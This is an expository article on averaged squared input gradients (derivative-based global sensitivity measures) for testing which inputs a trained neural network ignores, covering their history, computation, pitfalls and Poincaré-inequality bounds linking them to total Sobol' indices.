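# Averaged input gradients as a test of which features a neural network ignores

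## What is being averaged, and what does it mean for a network to use an input?

A trained neural network is a mathematical function that takes in a list of named numbers, such as a customer's age, credit limit and last month's payment, and returns one or a few numbers. People who rely on a network often want to know which inputs it ignores, but they can't read this directly off its weights. Lenders have a legal reason to find out. *Sensitivity based Neural Networks Explanations* (Horel, Mison and colleagues, 2018) notes that US credit law requires lenders to explain why they turned an applicant down and to show that they do not rely on discriminatory features.

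Averaging input gradients takes little computation and helps show whether a network uses an input. If one input changes by a very small amount while the others stay fixed, the change in the output divided by the change in the input approximates the partial derivative of the output with respect to that input. Analysts compute this derivative at many input points and average the squares. An average near zero suggests that the output hardly responds to the input. Analysts use this average mainly for screening, which means finding inputs they can set aside as unimportant. Ranking the important inputs is a separate and harder job, and *Gradient-based Active Learning with Gaussian Processes for Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) also treats the two as different steps.

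### The definition, and why the derivatives are squared

Write f(x) for the output and x = (x_1, …, x_d) for the inputs. The average squared derivative of input j is

ν_j = E[(∂f/∂x_j)²],

where E stands for the average over some distribution of inputs. In the literature on computer simulations the letters DGSM, for derivative-based global sensitivity measure, cover this quantity and a few relatives. Kucherenko and Iooss (2014), in *Derivative based global sensitivity measures*, single out ν_j as the most useful of them in practice. The word "global" refers to the averaging, since a derivative at one point describes the function only close to that point. The values ν_1, …, ν_d are also the diagonal entries of the average gradient outer product (AGOP), the matrix of averaged products of partial derivatives.

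The derivatives are squared before averaging because positive and negative values can cancel. Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz (2020), in *NeuralSens*, trained a network to predict daily electricity demand in Madrid, partly from temperature. Warmer days reduce heating demand in winter and increase cooling demand in summer, so the derivative is negative for part of the year and positive for another part, and a plain average would let the two partly cancel. In a simulated example from the same paper, the cancellation was almost complete. The target was x_1² − 0.5·x_2 plus a little noise, with x_1 symmetric around zero. The network's derivative for x_1 had a mean of about 0 and a standard deviation of about 2, so x_1 would look unused if judged by the signed average alone.

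Taking absolute values would prevent the cancelling just as well as squaring. Horel and Giesecke (2019), in *Significance Tests for Neural Networks*, also favor squaring because it keeps the statistic differentiable and helps distinguish large derivatives from small ones. Campolongo, Cariboni and Saltelli (2007), in *An effective screening design for sensitivity analysis of large models*, considered squares but kept absolute values, which they thought more robust.

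For screening, the disagreement matters less than it might seem. *Metric Tools for Sensitivity Analysis with Applications to Neural Networks* (Pizarroso, Alfaya and colleagues, 2023) puts both choices in one family, the generalised means of the absolute derivatives with an exponent α. The generalised mean is the mean absolute derivative at α = 1 and √ν_j at α = 2, and it approaches the largest absolute derivative at any data point as α grows without limit. Its value never falls as α rises, and if one member of the family is exactly zero on a dataset, all of them are.

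### A function with three inputs

Here is a function small enough to work by hand:

f(x) = 2·max(0, x_1) + 0.1·x_2 + 0·x_3.

Let the three inputs be independent, each with a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1). The piece max(0, x_1) is a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, a standard component of modern networks. It leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so its slope is 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones.

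The derivative with respect to x_1 is then 2 for half of the inputs and 0 for the other half. The squares are 4 and 0, which average to ν_1 = 2. The derivative with respect to x_2 is 0.1 everywhere, so ν_2 = 0.01. Since x_3 never affects the output, ν_3 = 0.

Two properties of this small example carry over to real networks. First, the gradient at a single point can miss an input that the network uses. At x_1 = −1 the gradient is (0, 0.1, 0), so x_2 looks like the only input in use, and we have to average over many points to detect x_1. Second, squaring exaggerates differences between slopes. Where the ReLU is active, the slope for x_2 is a twentieth of the slope for x_1, but ν_2 is a two-hundredth of ν_1.

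### Where the measure comes from

The idea has two origins. One lies with people who ran large simulators of physical systems and could not afford many runs. Morris (1991), in *Factorial Sampling Plans for Preliminary Computational Experiments*, proposed changing one input at a time from random starting points. The method divides the range of each input into a grid of levels, picks a grid point x, moves input j by a step Δ, and records the elementary effect

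[f(x with x_j + Δ) − f(x)] / Δ.

This is a finite-difference version of the derivative, with a large step. To save runs, Morris chained the steps into paths. Each path visits d + 1 points and changes every input once, so r paths take r(d + 1) runs and give r elementary effects per input. Morris took the mean μ of each input's effects as a sign of overall influence and their standard deviation σ as a sign of curvature or interaction. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) calls the method the most widely used screening approach.

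The mean μ suffers from the cancellation described above. Campolongo and colleagues replaced it with μ*, the mean of the absolute effects. They found that μ* ranks inputs much as the total Sobol' index (defined below) does, a variance-based measure that takes more computation, but they did not prove a link. Sobol' and Kucherenko (2009) proved one in *Derivative based global sensitivity measures and their link with global sensitivity indices*, after replacing the finite step with a true derivative and squaring it. Kucherenko and Iooss credit an earlier measure that averages derivatives to Sobol' and Gershman, and the acronym DGSM to an earlier paper by Kucherenko and others. Using derivatives also fixes a problem in Morris's scheme, where a step Δ comparable to an input's whole range can miss any structure finer than itself. A recent survey, *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling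 for Simulations* (2026), reports a classification in which derivative-based methods are one of four families of global sensitivity analysis.

The other origin is work on neural networks that aimed to make them smaller by deleting inputs. Zurada (1994), *Neural Networks Modeling for Yield Enhancement in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, is a grant report with an appended paper by Zurada, Aleksander Malinowski and Ian Cloete. The paper's short bibliography includes none of the simulation literature. The three defined the sensitivity of a trained network as the partial derivative of an output with respect to an input, and proposed summarising it over the training set by its root mean square, mean absolute value or maximum. They preferred the root mean square, partly because training also minimises a mean square. Their pruning rule was to sort the inputs by score, find the largest gap, and drop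 the inputs below it.

Their first experiment used four random inputs and two outputs. One output depended on x_1 and x_2, the other on x_2 and x_3. After they trained the network on 81 examples, x_3 and x_4 had low scores for the first output, and x_1 and x_4 had low scores for the second. Only x_4 scored low for both, which made it the candidate for removal. A new network without x_4 reached the same accuracy, a mean squared error of 0.001 per example. When they removed an input that did not meet the rule for removal, the error stayed near 0.25.

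By 2000 there were many such methods. In *Influence of Weight-Decay Training in Input Selection Methods*, Fernández-Redondo and Hernández-Espinosa (2000) compared sixteen ways of selecting inputs from a trained network, five of them based on the sensitivity of the outputs. Statisticians then turned the score into a test. In *Statistical Inference, the Bootstrap, and Neural-Network Modeling*, White and Racine (2001) used resampling to decide whether an input "belongs" in a network model. Horel and Giesecke later worked out the large-sample distribution of the mean squared derivative for networks with one hidden layer.

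### How to compute it

For a network the calculation is short.

1. Draw N input points from the chosen distribution, or take N rows of the data.
2. At each point, run the network forward, then run one backward pass from the output to the inputs. This gives all d partial derivatives.
3. Square each derivative.
4. For each input, average its N squares.

The backward pass applies the chain rule layer by layer, multiplying weights by the slopes of activation functions such as the ReLU. Training uses the same procedure to find derivatives with respect to the weights, so every deep-learning library already includes it. According to Kucherenko and Iooss, computing all d derivatives takes no more computation than four to six evaluations of the function, however many inputs there are. Finite differences would need d + 1 evaluations at each point, which is practical for the 23 inputs of a credit model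 but not for an image with 150,000 pixel values. In their credit-default experiment, Horel and colleagues scored a network on 25,000 customers in half a second, while LIME, which fits a separate simple model around each prediction, took six hours.

Averaging the derivatives before squaring them lets positive and negative values cancel again. Differentiating the training loss instead of the output is a worse mistake. For a squared-error loss, the derivative with respect to x_j is 2(f − y)·∂f/∂x_j, where y is the correct label. This is zero wherever the output matches the label, so a network that had memorised its training data would appear to use none of its inputs. Programmers also often sum the outputs of a whole batch and differentiate the sum, which is sound only if no example's output depends on another example's inputs, a condition that batch normalisation breaks in training mode.

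The ReLU has no derivative at exactly zero, so software has to assign one; NeuralSens uses 0. This case almost never occurs with continuous inputs, but it can be more common when the data contain many exact zeros.

Sampling error is usually small. In the three-input example, an estimate of ν_1 from 1,000 random points has a standard error of about 0.06 around the true value of 2. The estimates of ν_2 and ν_3 have no sampling error, because those derivatives are the same everywhere.

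### Choices that change the answer

The formula leaves several things open, and two careful people can get very different numbers from the same network.

The averaged gradient depends on which output is differentiated. A classifier usually computes an unbounded score for each class, called a logit, and then converts these scores into probabilities. With two classes and a single logit z, the probability is p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and its derivative with respect to an input is p(1 − p) times the derivative of the logit. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99, so after squaring, the same slope in the logit counts over 600 times as much at p = 0.5 as at p = 0.99. A network that gives nearly every example a probability close to 0 or 1 will therefore have small probability gradients for every input, including the inputs that determine its predictions.

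Logit gradients can also mislead when there are several classes. The softmax function, which turns logits into probabilities, depends only on the differences between them. Adding the same function of x_j to every logit therefore changes each logit's derivative with respect to x_j but leaves the probabilities unchanged. Taking gradients of the differences between logits avoids this problem.

When a network has many outputs, one must also combine the scores across them. Pizarroso and colleagues average them in NeuralSens, while Zurada takes the largest, which is safer when choosing inputs to delete.

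The size of ν_j depends on the units of the input. If a length is entered in millimetres instead of metres, and the first layer's weights shrink to match, the function is the same but each derivative is a thousand times smaller and ν_j is a million times smaller. Fernández-Redondo and Hernández-Espinosa rescaled every input to the interval from 0 to 1 for this reason. Pujol and Weber also strongly recommend scaling in *morris {sensitivity}*, the documentation of a widely available routine for Morris's method. SALib, a Python library for sensitivity analysis, removes the units afterwards by multiplying the mean squared finite difference by the squared range of the input and dividing by π² times the variance of the output. A score of exactly zero stays zero under any change of units, but a small nonzero score means little unless the scale of the input is known.

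The scores also depend on the distribution used for averaging. Sobol' and Kucherenko spread the inputs evenly over a cube or draw them independently of one another. Work on neural networks mostly averages over the rows of the dataset, including their correlations. Horel and Giesecke leave the choice of weighting open, and their examples are a uniform weight, a uniform weight on part of the space, and the distribution of the data. This choice can determine whether a score is zero. Suppose f = max(0, x_1 − x_2 − 1) and x_1 and x_2 are always equal in the data. The ReLU is off at every data point, so both scores are 0. If the two inputs are instead drawn independently from standard normal distributions, the ReLU is on about 24% of the time and both scores are about 0.24. Both results are correct, but the first describes the function only where the data lie, while the second includes combinations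 of inputs that the data never contain.

Categorical inputs are the most awkward case. Programmers often give each category its own column, with 1 in the column that applies and 0 in the rest (one-hot encoding). Horel and colleagues argue that the derivative measures suit these columns as they stand, since the network treats them as continuous numbers. That seems too quick, because the derivative describes changing one column while the others stay fixed, and a real customer's columns cannot change that way. Suppose that marital status has two columns, z_1 and z_2, and enters the network only through the term 3·z_1 + 3·z_2 − 3. For every real customer z_1 + z_2 = 1, so the term is always 0 and marital status makes no difference. Yet both derivatives are 3 and both scores are 9. A better check is to switch a customer from one category to another and compare the outputs.

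Embeddings replace each category with a learned vector of numbers. Derivatives are then defined only with respect to the vector's coordinates, not the category itself, and the scale of those coordinates is arbitrary. Doubling every vector and halving the weights applied to them leaves the function unchanged but reduces the scores to a quarter of their original values.

### Four things "use" can mean

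We have not yet defined "uses" and "ignores." People mean at least four things by them, and a network can use an input in one sense while ignoring it in another.

The plainest sense of "use" is functional dependence. The output depends on x_j if changing x_j alone changes the output somewhere in the domain, even if such inputs never appear in the data.

The conditional effect measures how much x_j moves the output when x_j varies as it does in the data given the values of the other inputs. It is the variance of the output with the other inputs fixed, averaged over their values: E[Var(f | X_−j)], where X_−j stands for all inputs except j.

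Association is statistical dependence between x_j and the output. Correlation among the inputs is enough to produce it, even if the network never reads x_j.

An input is relevant if it helps to predict the label in the data, regardless of what a particular network does with it. A claim of relevance should specify whether the input helps alone or in addition to the other inputs, because the two can differ.

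The function f = x_1 shows how all four differ. Suppose x_1 and x_2 are both standard normal with a correlation of 0.9, and the correct label is x_2.

| | x_1 | x_2 |
|---|---|---|
| Functional dependence | yes | no |
| Conditional effect | 0.19 | 0 |
| Association (correlation with the output) | 1 | 0.9 |
| Relevance (share of label variance it predicts alone) | 0.81 | 1 |
| Average squared derivative ν_j | 1 | 0 |

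The network ignores x_2 completely, so ν_2 = 0 is correct. Still, x_2 correlates at 0.9 with the output and is the better predictor of the label. The conditional effect of x_1 is only 0.19 because, once x_2 is known, the remaining variance of x_1 is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. If x_2 were an exact copy of x_1, the conditional effect of x_1 would be 0, even though x_1 would still be the only input in the formula.

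Now suppose the label is x_1. The network predicts it perfectly, and x_2 alone explains 81% of the label's variance but adds nothing once x_1 is known. Only the relevance row of the table changes. Computing ν_j requires a network and some input points but no labels, so the score alone cannot show which features are predictive in the data.

Writers fairly often switch between these senses. Horel and colleagues describe their score as ranking features by "predictive power as learned by the model", which conflates relevance and dependence. Horel and Giesecke are more careful. Their null hypothesis concerns f_0, the true relation between inputs and label, but they compute their statistic from f_n, the network fitted to n examples, so they need a theorem to connect the two. The theorem assumes, among other things, a single hidden layer that widens as the data grow. *Permutation-based Hypothesis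 Testing for Neural Networks* (2023), which uses the same mean of squared derivatives, warns that if the network fits badly, its derivatives may not reflect the true relationship. They are still the derivatives of that network, though, so they can be used to study what it ignores even when the fit is bad.

Outside the derivative literature, *Learning Global Sensitivity Indices from Observational Data* (Vannucci, 2026) draws a similar distinction with two indices. One measures an input's share of the variability in the systematic response. The other measures how much predictive performance depends on having the input available, across different subsets of predictors. The paper finds that the two indices carry complementary information.

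### Splitting the variance: the total Sobol' index

When the inputs are independent, the conditional effect has a well-known normalised form, the usual yardstick for judging ν_j. It rests on a way of splitting f into parts:

f(x) = f_0 + Σ f_i(x_i) + Σ f_ij(x_i, x_j) + … + f_12…d(x_1, …, x_d).

The constant f_0 is the mean of f. Each f_i is the contribution of input i alone, each f_ij is what inputs i and j jointly add beyond their separate contributions, and so on up to the term for all d inputs. Requiring every term to average to zero over each of its own inputs makes the split unique. If the inputs are also independent, the terms are uncorrelated, so the variance D of the output is the sum of their variances.

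The first-order Sobol' index S_j is the variance of f_j divided by D. It leaves out interactions, so it can be zero even when f depends on input j. For f = x_1·x_2 with independent standard normal inputs, both first-order indices are 0 because all the variance comes from the interaction term. The total Sobol' index is the sum of the variances of all terms that include input j, divided by D. In this example, it is 1 for each input. Total indices can sum to more than 1 because each interaction is counted once for every input involved.

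Two other formulas give the same number. Campolongo and colleagues write it as

S_j^tot = E[Var(f | X_−j)] / D,

the conditional effect as a share of the output variance. Sobol' and Kucherenko also use a version that lends itself to sampling. Take a random point, redraw only its jth coordinate, and square the difference between the two outputs; half the average of these squares, divided by D, is the total index. The half comes from the fact that two independent draws of a quantity differ, in mean square, by twice its variance. In this setting the total index is zero exactly when the output does not depend on x_j, leaving aside changes on sets of points with probability zero.

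In the three-input example, the term 2·max(0, x_1) has a variance of 2 − 2/π, or about 1.363, and the term 0.1·x_2 has a variance of 0.01. There are no interactions, so the total indices are about 0.993, 0.007 and 0. Here ν_j ranks the inputs in the same order, but it measures something different. *Active Learning for Derivative-Based Global Sensitivity Analysis with Gaussian Processes* (2024) describes variance-based measures as reflecting an input's contribution to the variability of the output, and derivative-based ones as reflecting the variability of the gradient. A function that oscillates rapidly within a narrow range of values can have steep slopes and very little variance.

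Sobol' and Kucherenko used derivatives to save computing time. They had in mind simulators that take more than several minutes per run, which makes the many runs needed for a variance-based index impractical. This reason is weaker for a neural network, which evaluates in a tiny fraction of a second, but derivatives still save computation when there are many inputs. Estimating total indices by redrawing takes a fresh set of evaluations for each input, while a single backward pass returns the derivatives for all of them. We can use ν_j in place of the total index because Sobol' and Kucherenko proved that the total index is at most a multiple of ν_j.

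## When does a small value prove that an input hardly matters?

The multiple depends only on how the input itself varies. If the inputs are independent, then

S_j^tot ≤ C_j·ν_j / D.

Here D is the variance of the output and C_j is the Poincaré constant of input j, the smallest number C such that the variance of any function of x_j alone is at most C times its mean squared derivative. Sobol' and Kucherenko proved the inequality for uniform and normal inputs, and others later extended it to most continuous distributions used in practice. If the right-hand side is 0.01, input j accounts for at most 1% of the output variance, alone or through interactions with other inputs, however complicated the network is. If it is 0, the output does not depend on x_j.

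Multiplying by C_j also removes the dependence on units, because any change of units that shrinks ν_j enlarges C_j by the same factor. SALib's rescaled score is this bound for a uniform input.

### The proof

The proof starts from a fact about functions of one variable: a function cannot stray far from its mean without sloping somewhere. For an input X that is uniform between 0 and 1, a few lines are enough to show this. The variance of g(X) is half the mean squared difference between g(X) and g(Y), where Y is a second independent draw. That difference is the integral of the slope g′ between the two points. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its square is at most |X − Y| times the integral of g′² over the same stretch. Now average over all pairs. A point t contributes only when one draw falls below it and the other above, and adding up those cases gives

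Var(g) ≤ ∫ ½·t(1 − t)·g′(t)² dt.

The factor ½·t(1 − t) is never more than 1/8, so the variance is at most 1/8 of the mean squared slope. The best possible constant is slightly smaller, 1/π², about 0.101, but takes more work to prove.

Going from one variable to many takes four steps.

1. Split f into its Sobol' terms and let u_j be the sum of all the terms that contain x_j. The other terms do not change with x_j, so u_j and f have the same derivative with respect to x_j. The terms are uncorrelated, so the variance of u_j is D·S_j^tot.
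2. Hold the other inputs at any values you like. Every term in u_j averages to zero over x_j, so u_j, seen as a function of x_j alone, has mean zero.
3. Apply the one-variable inequality to that function. Its mean square over x_j is at most C_j times the mean square of ∂f/∂x_j over x_j.
4. Average both sides over the other inputs. The left side becomes D·S_j^tot and the right side becomes C_j·ν_j. Divide by D.

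The argument uses independence in steps 1 and 3. In step 1, it makes the terms uncorrelated. In step 3, it ensures that the distribution of x_j doesn't depend on the other inputs, so the same constant works for all their values.

### Finding the constant

For a uniform input, the constant is the squared width of the interval divided by π², and for a normal input it is the variance σ². Neither constant can be smaller, because Sobol' and Kucherenko give functions for which the two sides of the inequality are equal. For a uniform input on the unit interval, the function is sin π(x_j − ½), which has variance ½ and mean squared slope π²/2. For a normal input, it is x_j minus its mean.

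Inputs often follow other distributions, and people often cut off the tails to exclude impossible values. Roustant, Barthe and Iooss (2018), in *Poincaré inequalities on intervals*, showed how to get the exact constant in such cases. Write the density as e^(−V(x)) on a bounded interval. The task is then to find the smallest positive λ for which the equation

g″ − V′·g′ = −λ·g

has a non-zero solution that is flat at both ends of the interval. The Poincaré constant is 1/λ, and the solution g is the function for which the bound is exact. For the uniform distribution V′ is zero, the solution on the unit interval is cos(πx), and λ is π², which gives the constant above.

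For most other distributions, the constant has to be computed numerically. A program cuts the interval into short pieces, approximates g by straight segments, and solves the resulting matrix problem. If the distribution has unbounded tails, the user widens the interval until the constant stops changing appreciably. The PoincareOptimal function in the R package "sensitivity" can be used for this calculation.

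| Distribution | Poincaré constant | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform on [0, 1] | 0.101 | 0.083 |
| Standard normal | 1 | 1 |
| Standard normal without values below −1.87 | 0.892 | 0.862 |
| Triangular on [−1, 1] | 0.173 | 0.167 |
| Exponential with rate 1 | 4 | 1 |

The constant is at least as large as the input's variance, because the function x minus its mean has a slope of 1 everywhere and the same variance as the input. The two are close for most distributions in the table. The exception is the exponential distribution, where the bound is four times the true effect even when that effect is linear.

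If the constant in the bound is too large, the bound can fail to screen out an input that hardly matters. In *Derivative-based global sensitivity measures: general links with Sobol' indices and numerical tests* (2012), Lamboni, Iooss and colleagues had already extended the guarantee beyond uniform and normal inputs, but their general formula can give a larger constant than necessary. For a normal input it gives 2πσ², over six times the necessary value. Roustant and colleagues compared the old and new constants on a 37-input simulator of floods on the river Vienne. One input, an adjustment to the slope at the twelfth river profile, had a true total index of 1.5%. With the same derivatives, the old constant gave a bound of 11.6% and the exact one gave 1.7%.

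### Using a 5% cutoff

Roustant and colleagues suggest treating an input as non-influential if the bound C_j·ν_j/D is below, say, 5%. This threshold is a convention, and they apply the same one to the total index itself. The bound just replaces that index with a number that is at least as large and takes less computation.

In the earlier example, f = 2·max(0, x_1) + 0.1·x_2 with standard normal inputs, all the constants are 1 and the output variance is about 1.373.

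- For x_1 the bound is 2/1.373, or about 1.46. No total index can exceed 1, so this is uninformative.
- For x_2 it is 0.01/1.373, or about 0.0073, which equals the true total index.
- For x_3 it is 0.

So the screen removes x_2 and x_3 and keeps x_1. The bound is exact for x_2 because f is linear in x_2, and only linear functions give equality under a normal distribution. The bend in the ReLU makes the bound for x_1 about 47% too large.

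How loose is the bound on less trivial functions? Sobol' and Kucherenko computed it for a smooth test function of 15 normal inputs, a mixture of linear, quadratic, sine and cosine terms. It exceeded the true total indices by between 0% and 26%. Functions with sharp bends do worse. A common benchmark, the g-function, multiplies together one factor per input,

(|4x_i − 2| + a_i) / (1 + a_i),

with each x_i uniform between 0 and 1. A larger a_i makes the input less important. The absolute value has the same kind of kink as a ReLU. The table below gives the figures of Kucherenko and Song (2016), in *Derivative-based Global Sensitivity Measures and Their Link with Sobol’ Sensitivity Indices*, for eight inputs. Its last column is a second bound, which puts less weight on slopes near the ends of the interval.

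| Input | a_i | True total index | Bound with 1/π² | Weighted bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x_1 | 0 | 0.788 | 3.828 | 3.149 |
| x_2 | 1 | 0.242 | 1.178 | 0.969 |
| x_3 | 4.5 | 0.034 | 0.167 | 0.137 |
| x_4 | 9 | 0.0105 | 0.0509 | 0.0418 |
| x_5 to x_8 | 99 | 0.0001 | 0.0005 | 0.0004 |

The ordinary bound is almost five times too large for every input. With a 5% cutoff, a screen based on this bound drops the last four inputs but keeps x_4, whose bound is just above the cutoff even though its real share is about 1%. It also keeps x_3, which a screen on the true indices would have dropped. The screen's only errors are keeping inputs that it could have dropped, and it drops none whose true index exceeds the cutoff.

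Lamboni and colleagues saw the same pattern in a test with 20 inputs drawn from five kinds of distribution. Ten inputs had total indices of 0.004 or less and bounds of 0.014 or less. One of the other ten had a total index of 0.165 but a bound of almost 8. A bound above the cutoff therefore doesn't prove that an input matters or that it doesn't.

Applying the cutoff to one input at a time is risky for networks with many inputs. Twenty inputs at 4% each would all count as negligible, yet together they could account for 80% of the variance. The total index of a group of inputs is at most the sum of its members' total indices, so one can add up the bounds and apply the cutoff to the sum. This seems to be the only sensible way to use the cutoff for an image with thousands of pixels.

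### What it costs to fix a screened input

People screen inputs to find ones they can ignore, and then usually set each of those inputs to a constant. *Estimating the approximation error when fixing unessential factors in global sensitivity analysis* (Sobol’, Tarantola and colleagues, 2007) derives the error this causes. Let δ be the mean squared change in the output divided by D. Always predicting the mean has δ = 1 on this scale, which Sobol′ (2001) uses for approximations in general.

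If we draw the fixed value at random from the input's distribution, the expected error is twice the total index, by the redrawing formula for that index. No fixed value can bring the error below the total index, because the best prediction without x_j, the average of f over x_j, has an error of S_j^tot.

The error can also be well above average. Sobol’ and colleagues show that, for any ε between 0 and 1, δ is below (1 + 1/ε)·S_j^tot with probability greater than 1 − ε. So the error is less than three times the total index in more than 50% of cases, and less than eleven times the index in more than 90%.

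The error can depend heavily on the value at which we fix an input, and the mean, though the obvious choice, may be a poor one. For x_4 in the g-function, the error is 0.0105 if we fix the input at 0.25 or 0.75. It is four times as large if we fix the input at its mean, 0.5, because the factor |4x − 2| has its minimum there. For x_2 in the three-input example, the mean is the best choice, with an error of 0.0073, while fixing x_2 at 3 raises the error to about 0.073.

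A 5% cutoff is less strict than it sounds. If we fix an input with a total index of 5% at a random value, the mean squared error is 10% of the output variance on average, so a typical error is about a third of the output's standard deviation. By Chebyshev's inequality, redrawing such an input could move the output by more than one standard deviation in up to 10% of cases. A lender could therefore reach different decisions on many applications. A stricter cutoff takes no extra computation.

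*Assessing the predictive impact of factor fixing* (2022) warns that fixing inputs can cause unexpectedly large errors even when the preliminary analysis suggests otherwise, and that the default value affects how many inputs one can fix. The safest response is to fix the inputs and measure how much the output changes, which takes little compute for a network. *An efficient methodology for the analysis and modeling of computer experiments* (Iooss and Marrel, 2017) builds a fast approximation to a slow simulator from the important inputs only. Instead of fixing the others, it models their effect as random noise whose size can vary with the important inputs.

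All of this applies only to a network with fixed weights. Deleting the column and retraining produces a different function, which the bound does not cover.

### Why not convert every input to a uniform one?

Converting every input to a uniform scale lets us use the simple uniform constant, but it can make the average squared derivative infinite. The conversion replaces x_j with its percentile, u_j, which is uniform between 0 and 1. This changes the derivatives but not the total indices, because the same cases still produce the same outputs.

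Roustant and colleagues illustrate this with f = x_1 + x_2 and standard normal inputs. On the original scale, both derivatives are 1, the output variance is 2, and the bound is ½ for each input, which is exact. On the percentile scale, the top 1% of cases lie between u = 0.99 and u = 1, while x runs from 2.3 to infinity. The slope with respect to u therefore grows without limit near the ends, fast enough that its mean square is infinite and the bound is useless even for this simple function.

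An infinite average is also hard to notice, because any finite sample gives a finite number, which keeps jumping upward as more extreme points come in. A ReLU network trained directly on the percentiles u_j avoids this problem. Its slopes with respect to u_j are bounded, and 1/π² is the right constant. The derivative and the constant have to refer to the same version of the input.

### Weighted inequalities

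The bound can be loose because it counts a steep slope equally wherever it occurs. A slope near the edge of a distribution has less effect on the variance than one in the middle, since it separates only a few cases from the rest. A weighted bound replaces ν_j with

E[w(x_j)·(∂f/∂x_j)²],

where w is a chosen weight, and uses a constant that suits the weight.

The inequality in the proof above already has this form, with w = ½·x(1 − x) and a constant of 1. Kucherenko and Song used it for uniform inputs. The resulting bound is exact for any function that is linear in x_j, whereas the ordinary bound is 22% too large. It also falls below the 5% cutoff for x_4 of the g-function. But for one of the six inputs of another benchmark, the Hartmann function, it was looser than the ordinary bound (0.550 against 0.540). Both are valid upper bounds and use the same derivatives, so one can compute both and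 keep the smaller.

Heredia, Joulin and Roustant (2024), in *On one dimensional weighted Poincaré inequalities for global sensitivity analysis*, turned this into a general method. Choose a strictly increasing or decreasing function g with mean zero, the shape that one expects the effect of x_j to have. If ρ is the density of the input on an interval starting at a, the weight

w(x) = −[1 / (g′(x)·ρ(x))] · ∫ g(y)·ρ(y) dy, integrated from a to x,

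makes the bound exact for effects of that shape, with a constant of 1. More precisely, it is exact when f is some function of the other inputs plus g(x_j) times another function of the other inputs. Interactions are therefore no obstacle if they only stretch or shrink the same curve.

A straight line is the natural default for g. For a normal input, it gives the constant weight σ², which leaves the bound unchanged. For an exponential input with rate 1, it gives w(x) = x, which makes the bound much tighter. For example, if f = x_1 + 0.2·x_2 and both inputs have this exponential distribution, the true total index of x_2 is 3.8%. The ordinary bound, with its constant of 4, is 15.4% and fails the cutoff, while the weighted bound equals the true index.

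Weights also work for inputs that have no ordinary Poincaré constant, such as those with heavy-tailed distributions, in which extreme values are far more common than under a normal distribution. The Pareto distribution, a common model for incomes, has no finite constant, but the linear choice of g gives it a usable weight whenever its variance is finite.

If a straight line is a poor guess, Heredia and colleagues fit an increasing or decreasing curve to the effect of x_j in a small sample (150 points in their tests) and use that curve as g. In a five-input test function with interactions, only this method gave a useful bound for the most important input, while the ordinary bound was above 1.

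The method works less well when the effect goes down and then up. In a flood model, the cost of maintaining a dyke fell and then rose with the dyke's height, and all the weighted bounds for height were poor. Flat stretches also cause trouble because the formula divides by g′, which is a real limitation for ReLU networks. The effect of x_1 in the three-input example is flat over half of its range, so we can't simply use it as g. The data-driven weights are most useful for smooth effects that rise or fall steadily.

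All these results assume that the inputs are independent. Heredia (2026), in *On weighted Poincaré inequalities for multivariate Liouville distributions*, relaxes this by requiring only that blocks of inputs be independent of each other, and allows dependence within each block.

### What the guarantee assumes

Real data break the independence assumption more often than any other. For example, a customer's income, credit limit and past payments are correlated, so the proof as it stands does not apply to them.

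The Poincaré constant must also be finite. Heavy tails can make it infinite, and so can a gap in the distribution, because a function can change entirely inside the gap, where no derivatives are sampled. Every dataset consists of isolated points with gaps between them, so the bound applies to the continuous distribution the rows were drawn from, and the rows are used only to estimate the average.

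Sobol' and Kucherenko give a cruder bound that avoids the constant. If the slope with respect to x_j never exceeds L in absolute value, the total index is at most σ_j²·L²/D, where σ_j² is the variance of the input. This bound requires only a finite variance, and it holds even if the input's distribution has gaps, provided the limit on the slope applies there too. For a ReLU network, one can compute a valid L by multiplying the absolute values of the weights along each path from x_j to the output and adding the products. In large networks this L is usually far too high to be useful, but it may be low enough for an input with tiny weights.

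The function must also be weakly differentiable, which in one dimension means that integrating its derivative gives back the function. A ReLU network meets this condition because it consists of linear pieces joined without jumps. A function with jumps fails it, since its slope can be zero almost everywhere while its value changes. Roustant and colleagues mention another function that fails, the Cantor function, which rises from 0 to 1 without jumps even though its slope is zero almost everywhere.

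The theorem is about the true average, but in practice we only have an estimate from a sample. An input that matters only in a rare region may show a zero derivative at every sampled point. If 1,000 independent points all give zero, we can say with 95% confidence that the region where the derivative is non-zero has a probability of at most about 0.3%. However many zeros we find, they limit ν_j only if we also know how steep the function can get in that region. With slopes of at most L, ν_j is at most 0.003·L². If we knew only that no slope in the three-input example exceeds 2, then 1,000 zero derivatives for x_3 would give a bound of about 0.9%, well below the cutoff.

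A network can process millions of points, which gives it an advantage over slow simulators. Roustant and colleagues note that industrial studies typically use between 100 and 1,000 runs. If the inputs are independent, we don't need more data, because we can make new points by drawing each input separately from its own column.

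## Does a large value mean that an input is important?

A large ν_j does not necessarily mean that an input is important, because the inequality gives only an upper bound on the total index. The input may dominate the output or contribute almost nothing to it.

Take

f = x_1 + 0.01·sin(1000·x_2)

with both inputs uniform between 0 and 1. The slope with respect to x_2 is 10·cos(1000·x_2), which swings between −10 and 10, so ν_2 is about 50. The slope with respect to x_1 is always 1, so ν_1 = 1. But the sine term has a variance of only about 0.00005, against 0.083 for x_1, and the total index of x_2 is 0.0006. By ν, x_2 leads by a factor of 50. By share of variance, it trails by a factor of more than 1,600.

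The upper bound for x_2 is about 61, although the quantity it bounds can't exceed 1. Differentiating a wave multiplies its height by its frequency, so a faster wave of the same height has the same variance but steeper slopes. This wave fits about 318 half-waves between 0 and 1, so the bound is too large by a factor of 318², or about 101,000.

### Rankings that go wrong

Few trained networks will contain a ripple this extreme, but much smoother functions can also produce a wrong ranking. Sobol' and Kucherenko give a counterexample with four uniform inputs:

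f = (x_1 − ½) + (x_2 − ½) + (x_3 − ½) + (x_4 − ½) + 50·(x_1 − ½)·(x_2 − ½)⁵.

| Input | Total index | ν_j | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| x_1 | 0.289 | 1.22 | 0.354 |
| x_2 | 0.289 | 3.26 | 0.938 |
| x_3 | 0.237 | 1.00 | 0.288 |
| x_4 | 0.237 | 1.00 | 0.288 |

Inputs 1 and 2 share the interaction term, so they have equal total indices. The fifth power is nearly flat in the middle of the range and steep at the ends. This adds a lot to the slope with respect to x_2 and little to the slope with respect to x_1, so ν_2 is larger than the other three values combined.

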